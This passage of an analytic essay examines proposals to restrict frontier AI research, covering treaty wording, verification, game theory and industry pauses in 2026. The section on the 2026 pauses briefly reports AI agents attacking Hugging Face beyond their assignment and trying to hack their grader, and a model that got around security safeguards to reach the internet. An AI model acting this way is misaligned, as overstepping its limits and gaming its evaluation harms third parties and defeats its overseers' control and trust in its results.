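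The division could update these categories as AI changed, and researchers could ask it whether a project was covered. In an emergency, the agreement's chief administrator could immediately change which research was restricted. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it sooner.

Much AI work would stay legal. People could keep using existing models, and the draft encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Anyone could train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission, as long as the work was not prohibited research. Developers planning a run between the two thresholds would have to submit the code and data and use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. The administrators could also make exceptions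 for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

An earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, was simpler and much broader. It covered any new method that would make frontier models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop or use, and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. An official could have applied it to FlashAttention at once, because FlashAttention makes models faster. Under the November 2025 wording, the official would have to judge whether the gain was dramatic enough to matter. The newer version spares more harmless work, but applying it requires predicting where a method will lead.

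Neither version of the treaty is ready to sign. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the drafters offer their text as an illustration and say they are not policymakers or "well-versed in international law".

### A method that serves safety and capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test of the draft, because it makes AI systems both safer and more useful. A developer shows people pairs of answers from a model and asks which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually taken to be

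$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. They were motivated partly by safety. People often cannot write down exactly what they want from a machine but can recognise it when they see it, so the method reduces the risk of giving the machine a badly specified objective. Companies now use it to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. It also made language models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which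 has 175 billion parameters.

An official applying Article VIII in 2017 might well have allowed the method, because its inventors had tested it on video games and simulated robots, which look like specific applications. By 2022 it was clearly a method for training general-purpose AI. The draft counts reinforcement-learning algorithms among the methods used to create frontier models, and its notes say that the restrictions must cover advances in post-training. Article VIII does not exempt research done for safety reasons.

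The official would still have to decide whether RLHF significantly increased capabilities "toward superintelligent performance", and the text allows either conclusion. She could say no, since people may prefer an answer because it is polite or follows their instructions, even if the model is no cleverer. Or she could say yes, because a small model had beaten one more than a hundred times its size.

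The answer also depends on what a researcher does with the method. The table applies the November 2025 wording to four imaginary projects.

| Project | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Use ordinary RLHF to make a hospital's chatbot more cautious | Allowed, within the limits on computing |
| Measure whether human judges reward flattery | Allowed, because it does not improve a training method |
| Get the same result from half as many human judgements | Unclear, because it saves labour but perhaps not much computing |
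| Replace the human judgements with automatic checks of mathematical answers | Restricted, and probably prohibited |

The last project is close to how DeepSeek trained R1. DeepSeek's formula for comparing a group of answers works the same way whether the rewards come from a program that checks mathematics or from a model of human preferences. Anyone who improved that formula would help both safety researchers and the developers of more capable reasoning models.

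Officials could classify such work as controlled and let a safety researcher continue under supervision. But the draft forbids publication only for prohibited research, so she could still publish her improved formula, and developers everywhere could use it. In a later study of verification, Scher suggests that officials review controlled research before publication, which could close this gap but would mean more censorship.

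A committee could therefore draw a line case by case, but researchers could not reliably tell where it was by reading Article VIII. Other regulators also work this way, and the committee's rulings would gradually make the line clearer. The harder problem is that the committee would have to foresee the long-range effects of new knowledge, which review boards for human experiments should not consider under American rules. It could easily predict these effects wrongly. In 2017, for example, it might have encouraged work on the transformer because it seemed to be an application to translation.

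MIRI's own researchers recognise some of this difficulty. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues graded the measures that a halt might need by how ready each was to use. They rated defining and prohibiting research on algorithms "medium", meaning it still needed significant effort. They gave tracking key researchers the top grade because it faced no technical obstacle.

### What inspectors would look at

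Scher's study, published in June 2026, considers how countries could check that others were obeying a ban, however governments defined it. It distinguishes three kinds of violator. The first is a secret government project with capable security and perhaps hidden data centres. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great expertise but generally obeys the law. The third is an academic or small group acting from conviction, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI.

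Inspectors know where OpenAI is and can ask to see its records, but they would first have to discover that a secret project existed. Scher therefore sorts 28 possible measures by what they target.

| Target | Number of measures | What officials would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | People, communications, payments and documents |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code, research plans, records, chip designs and finished models |
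| Declared chips | 5 | The programs, data and AI models running on them |
| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Very little, since these measures restrict access instead |

Governments would rely mainly on people to find secret projects. Employees might report what they had seen, and Scher suggests offering whistleblowers anonymity, money and asylum for their families. He models the reward on an American scheme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or payments for chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, and an international judge could authorise searches. Scher also lists polygraphs, although research has not shown that they screen people reliably.

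The number of people to watch is small by the standards of police work. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models. Allowing for companies that don't name their staff, they put the technical workforce of the top AI companies at about 5,000. David Luan, who then led an AI laboratory at Amazon, thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Far more people, tens of millions, have some basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft would have the United States and China interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and monitor where they were employed.

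Inspectors could examine much more at declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only signs of forbidden research, so no outsider would need to see the company's other secrets. Staff could register research plans in advance, as medical researchers do, and groups of employees from different departments could sign statements that they knew of no violation. Full-time inspectors could work inside a company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Officials could also test finished models. An unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had found a better method, but the tests would not show what that method was.

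At monitored data centres, inspectors could check whether the code for a training run used any unfamiliar technique. They could review the training data and measure electricity and memory use to learn what sort of work the chips were doing. If the chips ran an AI system capable of research, software could scan its inputs and outputs for work on forbidden topics.

The three remaining measures would make violations harder to commit but would not reveal them. Governments could prevent developers from creating AI systems that are good at AI research, stop such systems from spreading, and protect the algorithms and data that companies already keep secret. One possible rule would cap computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data.

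Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most useful measures against secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and of what AI systems are doing. He also thinks checking large training runs for new methods is especially valuable, because a secret discovery would be less useful if nobody could apply it on the biggest computers.

Some of these measures are closer to ready than others. Governments already know how to interview people and protect informants. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave whistleblowing and espionage their highest grade and automated auditors their lowest, which is for technology without a working prototype. A year later, Scher pointed to commercial AI tools that review code for bugs and security flaws. To adapt these tools to recognise forbidden research, someone would still have to define what is forbidden.

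Scher remains "uncertain about how easy it will be for countries to verify" a research ban, and sees grounds for both optimism and pessimism. He was franker in a talk the year before, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), where he called this part of the plan one of its "weak points" and said the approach was to throw many methods at the problem and "hope that it works".

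### What a chemical inspector can see

Several of these ideas come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. As *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a 2025 forum post, explains, the convention's inspectorate sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, Schedule 2 for those with small-scale civilian uses and Schedule 3 for those with large-scale ones. The post suggests sorting AI in a similar way, with autonomous weapons in the first group, AI agents in the second and personalised advertising in the third. This might help regulate products, but a learning algorithm could belong to all three groups.

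A chemical inspector can take a physical sample and identify the nerve agent sarin by its structure, regardless of who made it or why. Some chemicals also have legitimate uses. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, for example, but factories use it to make plastics. In such cases, the inspector can compare the quantity on site with what the factory needs for its business. Inspectors can also verify destruction, as they have for most of the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that countries have declared.

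Inspectors cannot measure an algorithm as they would a stock of chemicals, and deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist. The nearest equivalents to such a stock are chips, which inspectors can count, and large training runs, which they can measure. A ban on research would therefore be easiest to verify where it overlapped with limits on computing, and hardest to verify for small experiments like those behind the transformer.

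The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The inspected country has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it. No country has ever used this power. The draft AI agreement would give inspectors access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But its Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would therefore have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, as is expected under the draft.

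The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for two decades, with tens of thousands of workers at dozens of sites. Western governments got their first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. His defection supports Scher's high opinion of whistleblowers, but it came after the programme had run for most of two decades despite having so many potential informants, and a secret AI project might employ only a few hundred people.

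### How much would a ban deter?

Scher expects effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level under the proposed agreement. Researchers would risk punishment, perhaps including prison, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw their money. He calls the figure informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

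Scher's estimate is less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares's guess. If 99.9 per cent of researchers gave up and the others carried on as before, research effort would fall to 0.1 per cent of its previous level. Scher's range is 10 to 100 times higher, though the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Neither is based on data about comparable bans.

A rough calculation shows what Scher's range might mean. Suppose that better algorithms currently reduce the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, so that a tenfold reduction takes 2.1 years. If the rate of progress is proportional to effort, cutting effort by 90 per cent makes progress ten times slower. Progress might slow less, because fewer people would duplicate one another's work and the remaining researchers might choose the best ideas. To allow for this, the last column uses a rate proportional to the square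 root of effort.

| Remaining effort | Time for a tenfold saving, if progress is proportional to effort | Time if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 per cent | 21 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 per cent | 210 years | 21 years |

Even the least favourable of these reductions would delay progress by several years. But the calculation assumes that the remaining researchers are typical. A secret government project might keep some of the best ones and give them plenty of chips, and the threat of prison would not deter people whose government had ordered the work. If AI systems took over most research, the number of people willing to break the law would also matter much less.

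### Objections and replies

Enforcement would put thousands of innocent people under surveillance. Foreign officials might question them about their work, and monitoring software might record what they did on their office computers. Scher's list even includes secure workplaces where researchers could not bring personal devices. His main reply is that automated systems could do much of the monitoring and flag only suspicious activity for human review. That would protect trade secrets better than researchers' privacy, since they would still know that a machine was reading everything they wrote at work. Whistleblower schemes are far less intrusive, and Scher considers them among the most effective measures.

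Governments could also turn these powers against their critics. A regime could try to silence a computer scientist by accusing her of forbidden research, and the charge would be hard to disprove because the boundary is vague. Scher acknowledges that bad actors could use some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft agreement has some safeguards, such as letting a researcher's home country oversee interviews by foreign inspectors. This might protect the researcher from a foreign government, but it would do little to encourage her to inform on her own government.

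Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. The comparison will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon. For anyone who doubts that it is coming, the surveillance powers are a definite drawback, while the tyranny they might prevent is hypothetical.

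Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. Violators could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. Large ones are fairly easy to find, because 10,000 H100s draw about seven megawatts of electricity before cooling and need substantial power lines. The best protection against small ones is that a hidden project must still recruit rare experts, and other countries can notice when those experts disappear from their usual jobs. That protection weakens as AI systems learn to do the experts' work, so advocates want an agreement before then.

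A ban would also harm research that it was meant to allow. If the penalties were severe and the boundary unclear, careful scientists would avoid permitted work near it, and universities might cancel courses on neighbouring topics. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage" outside AI but concede that the restriction might have to be "somewhat broad" within it. To limit the harm, they propose the approved list of techniques, the exceptions for particular uses and the right to ask for a ruling. These would help most if the division answered quickly. The American suspension of dangerous virus research in 2025 is a discouraging precedent because it also affected tuberculosis studies.

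Safety research could suffer most, because much of it consists of experiments on how to train capable models. Some researchers would rather continue under strict controls and use advanced AI systems to help solve the safety problem. Scher and colleagues reply that such systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem in time, and that a halt of decades would let people work on it without rushing. But those people would have to work on weaker models, and the draft does not guarantee that they could legally develop a better way of making a model safe.

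## What would restrictions cost, and would anyone keep to them?

A halt would hurt safety researchers, but also doctors, engineers and ordinary users, who would have to wait for any benefits of better methods. Outsiders would also learn less about any work that continued. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the effects of sharing AI research, which are roughly the opposite of the effects of banning publication. He found openness mostly beneficial in the short term but possibly dangerous in the long term.

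### The cost of delay

Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so publishing it spreads the benefit at almost no cost. Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a small immediate effect, because so much was already public. Over several years, the effect also depends on whether companies would keep paying for research that rivals can copy. Bostrom argued that some would, because an inventor still has a head start and may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it finds a better way to reach its own ore. He judged that faster AI progress would probably do more good than harm in the short and medium term.

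Restricting basic research is also an imprecise way to prevent harm. A government can ban the code for an autonomous weapon without restricting other software. But machine-learning researchers look for general methods that work on many kinds of task, as Bostrom pointed out, so a ban on better learning algorithms would hold back medical software as well as weapons.

People who favour a ban reply that existing models and narrow tools would stay legal. They add that most of the other benefits would only be delayed, whereas extinction is permanent. But some people would die before those benefits arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

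Bostrom put the world's death rate at almost 1 per cent a year. If advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is an extravagant assumption, then by a rough calculation each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 1 per cent of the people now alive. For them, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by about ten percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of one percentage point would be enough. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a long halt for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent all those generations from living.

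### Scrutiny from outside

In an October 2024 article in *Science*, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and several colleagues warned that if regulators limited access to AI models, engineers could not adapt them, outsiders would know less about how they work, and a few companies would control the technology. The article, which Princeton Engineering summarises in *For AI, secrecy often doesn’t improve security*, is about access to models rather than the publication of algorithms.

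They asked regulators to consider marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with a closed model or a search engine. For example, a criminal can use a model to write a deceptive email to a particular victim, but the harder part is getting the email's malware past browsers, operating systems and email services, which block much of it. Improving those defences would therefore help more than restricting the model.

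Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues argued that the evidence of extra risk from open models was thin, not that the models were harmless. That evidence came from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2. By 2026 AISI was testing whether models could attack whole simulated networks by themselves, and a model that can do so adds much more risk than one that drafts emails. The marginal-risk test is still useful and applies to algorithms too. If rivals would discover a method within four months, keeping it secret prevents at most four months of harm.

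Supporters of restriction can also separate scrutiny from publication. Bostrom favoured a partial openness in which outsiders supervise a project's plans and contribute to its safety work. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They could publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

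Such evaluators might notice things that no published paper would reveal, such as a manager ignoring a warning. But a small team cannot replace the thousands of researchers who read a published method, try to reproduce it and find its mistakes.

### Time for safety work

Bostrom's main long-term worry about openness was that it would narrow the gap between competitors. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data. Suppose making a system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished. A company with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but a company with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The leader faces the same problem if safety features make its system slower.

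He also expected greater openness to speed up other AI research more than safety research, because safety researchers publish most of their work anyway. If he is right, restricting the publication of capability research could give safety researchers more time.

The leading American companies already hide their methods, yet they still seem to be separated by only weeks or a few months. None of them could stop for six months and expect to keep its lead unless the others stopped too.

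A pause is also less useful if it comes too early. Amodei thought pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can do these things, he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reason to delay the next generation of models while still allowing experiments on the present one.

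### Who would hold the power

Any restriction that lets selected laboratories continue gives them an advantage. Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that a small group could keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Preventing that was one of the reasons OpenAI's founders gave for starting the company.

But openness would not necessarily help small groups. If the algorithms are public, whoever has the most computers, usually a rich company or government, is likely to lead. If they are secret, a small company might get ahead through one lucky discovery.

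Secrecy can also favour large groups. Suppose building superintelligence takes two discoveries, and each group has a small chance of making either one, proportional to its size. If nobody publishes, a laboratory ten times the size of its rival is about a hundred times as likely to make both. Once somebody publishes one discovery, the larger laboratory is only ten times as likely to make the other.

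MIRI answers that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence, so no laboratory could monopolise it. That answer works only if the ban also binds governments. Even then, the officials who grant exceptions would have a great deal of power over science and industry.

### Why each country might continue

A government willing to accept all these drawbacks might still refuse to bear them alone. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI research or continue it. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

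| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains its research, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by restraining its research and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained their research. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

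Inspections can make an agreement hold. Suppose A promises restraint but cheats, and B has a probability *q* of finding out in time to resume its own research. A gets 1 if B finds out and 4 if it doesn't, or on average

$$4-3q$$

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so A gains by cheating only if *q*, the chance of being caught, is less than one third. Inspections have to be better when leaders place a higher value on getting ahead. If A expects it to be worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need more than a 78 per cent chance of catching A to deter it from cheating.

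Fear of a shared disaster changes the numbers in another way. Suppose AI might escape human control and harm both countries if either one continues, and each country counts this risk as a loss of 2.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | –2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, –2 | –1, –1 |

A now prefers restraint if B also restrains its research, since A gets 3 by restraining and 2 by continuing. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But a race is also stable, because if B continues, A gets –1 by continuing and –2 by stopping. With these numbers, A should choose restraint only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it too. Inspections would help by giving each country grounds to believe that the other will restrain its research.

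Whether mutual restraint is stable also depends on the value of getting ahead. If that were worth 10 before subtracting the risk, the shared loss would have to exceed 7 for restraint to be stable. But if a race between two countries were much more dangerous than one country continuing alone, each might do better to stop even if the other did not.

### Would the major powers agree?

The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* takes a view close to the first table's. It argues that no major power will promise not to develop its algorithms while its adversaries are improving theirs, openly or in secret, and calls bans and pauses "largely futile". The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, prefers informal norms and constant communication between countries. It accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses,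 but wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities.

Countries sometimes give up weapons that their rivals could build. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines which past agreements lasted and finds that states resist giving up anything with high military value, however terrible it is. Most countries have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which cause far more suffering. Better learning algorithms would be useful to almost every army and industry, so by this standard a ban looks unlikely.

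It is more encouraging that a deal on AI would depend mainly on two countries, the United States and China. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could similarly reach agreements that other countries then followed.

But Lamberth and Scharre also found that countries keep to simple rules better than complicated ones, and that an accident can end their restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. A research ban with unclear boundaries would risk similar accidents, since a scientist could break it without realising.

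Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable, but they think countries might agree to prohibit some uses. They also warn that governments are reluctant to allow inspections because inspections can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the opposing case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that the United States and China would both lose from a race, because either might be overtaken, the race might lead to war, and both might lose control of the AI they built. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which suggests that it isn't consistently racing either. They think American talk about a race could push China into one.

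Public behaviour is weak evidence about what a government does in secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The argument also works only if leaders believe in the shared danger, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that the prize for getting ahead is very large.

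Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring a research ban requires, and like MIRI, they expect better algorithms to undermine limits on hardware. They have more hope for joint research on safety, which would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.

The United States and China have at least started to talk. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither measure restricts ideas, experiments, training runs or releases, but they might help each country judge what the other is likely to do.

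### Restraint before 2026

Companies can also withhold research without a treaty. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published a copy of similar size.

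OpenAI described GPT-2's design in a paper from the start, so its staged release restricted only the weights. The release encouraged AI researchers to debate when to withhold a model, but nobody agreed on a rule that bound other companies.

The letter Russell signed in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. It called for a six-month halt only to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk, who also signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

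### The pauses of 2026

Companies became more willing to slow down after a serious failure. During a test in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. In August, Siegler compared the leading companies to racing drivers slowing down behind a safety car, but noted that they had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026).

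The following month, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", linking his plan to an open letter of the same name. He was worried by the attack, and by signs that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators, and democratic countries to coordinate limits on progress and seek agreements with authoritarian ones. But he said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

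Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who can watch its work but do not restrain it. The letter was not binding, so it did not restrain anything by itself either.

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the pause followed an incident in which one of the company's models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

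OpenAI's pause shows that a company will give up some progress when its own systems are out of control. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so only to protect others, because OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix its security.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These measures might lead a company to cancel a dangerous training run or release, but the accord does not forbid either.

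### Six weeks and fourteen days

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic's next step, on 30 November, was to put off pre-training its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is a better test of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

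The six-week delay held up one large training run. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the lost time. With rivals so close, a leading company could not wait much longer than that without risking its place.

Anthropic is trying a second measure that comes closer to restraining research. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make later models more capable. This restrains experiments, and it may also delay new ideas, because AI systems now do some of the thinking. The effect is probably small. If a company trained such a model every six months, 14 days would be about 8 per cent of the cycle, and the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, a third to a half of the same cycle.

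In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic's example does much good. Amodei hopes that careful practices at a leading company will spread to its competitors, but thezvi objects that a company has to race in order to lead, which encourages the others to race too.

### A limit on how clever AI may become

Hours after Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how much smarter than people it can be. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold.

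OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

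A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a fixed cap on computing, which becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Perplexity measures the trained model's performance, so a developer who reached the threshold with a better algorithm would also have to stop there. Researchers could still discover and publish the algorithm, since the limit would apply only to models.

But perplexity misses some of the most important progress. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model like o1 could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. Laboratories also calculate perplexity differently, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not set the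 first limit, name an enforcer or specify the consequences for a company that ignored the limit.

### A law, and its opponents

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress make the rules binding through a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most capable models. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that lacked adequate safeguards. The law would therefore restrict training runs, releases and some experiments, but not the publication of algorithms.

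A law could also protect companies that slow down together. Without one, a court might treat competitors that agreed to delay their products as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to the Chinese version of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei suggests limited exemptions from competition law for cooperation on safety.

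Critics suspect the AI companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. A slowdown might also save the companies money, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. Jensen Huang opposes a slowdown, but he runs Nvidia, which would sell them fewer chips if one happened.

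Anthropic's share price rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public. But a broker also recommended the shares that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that the delay did not alarm investors. They might also react differently to a delay of several years.

By December 2026, two of the leading companies were asking for limits on their own work, while Trump remained sceptical of a slowdown. Neither company wanted to stop AI research. Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He also believes careful developers can make it safe, and said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.
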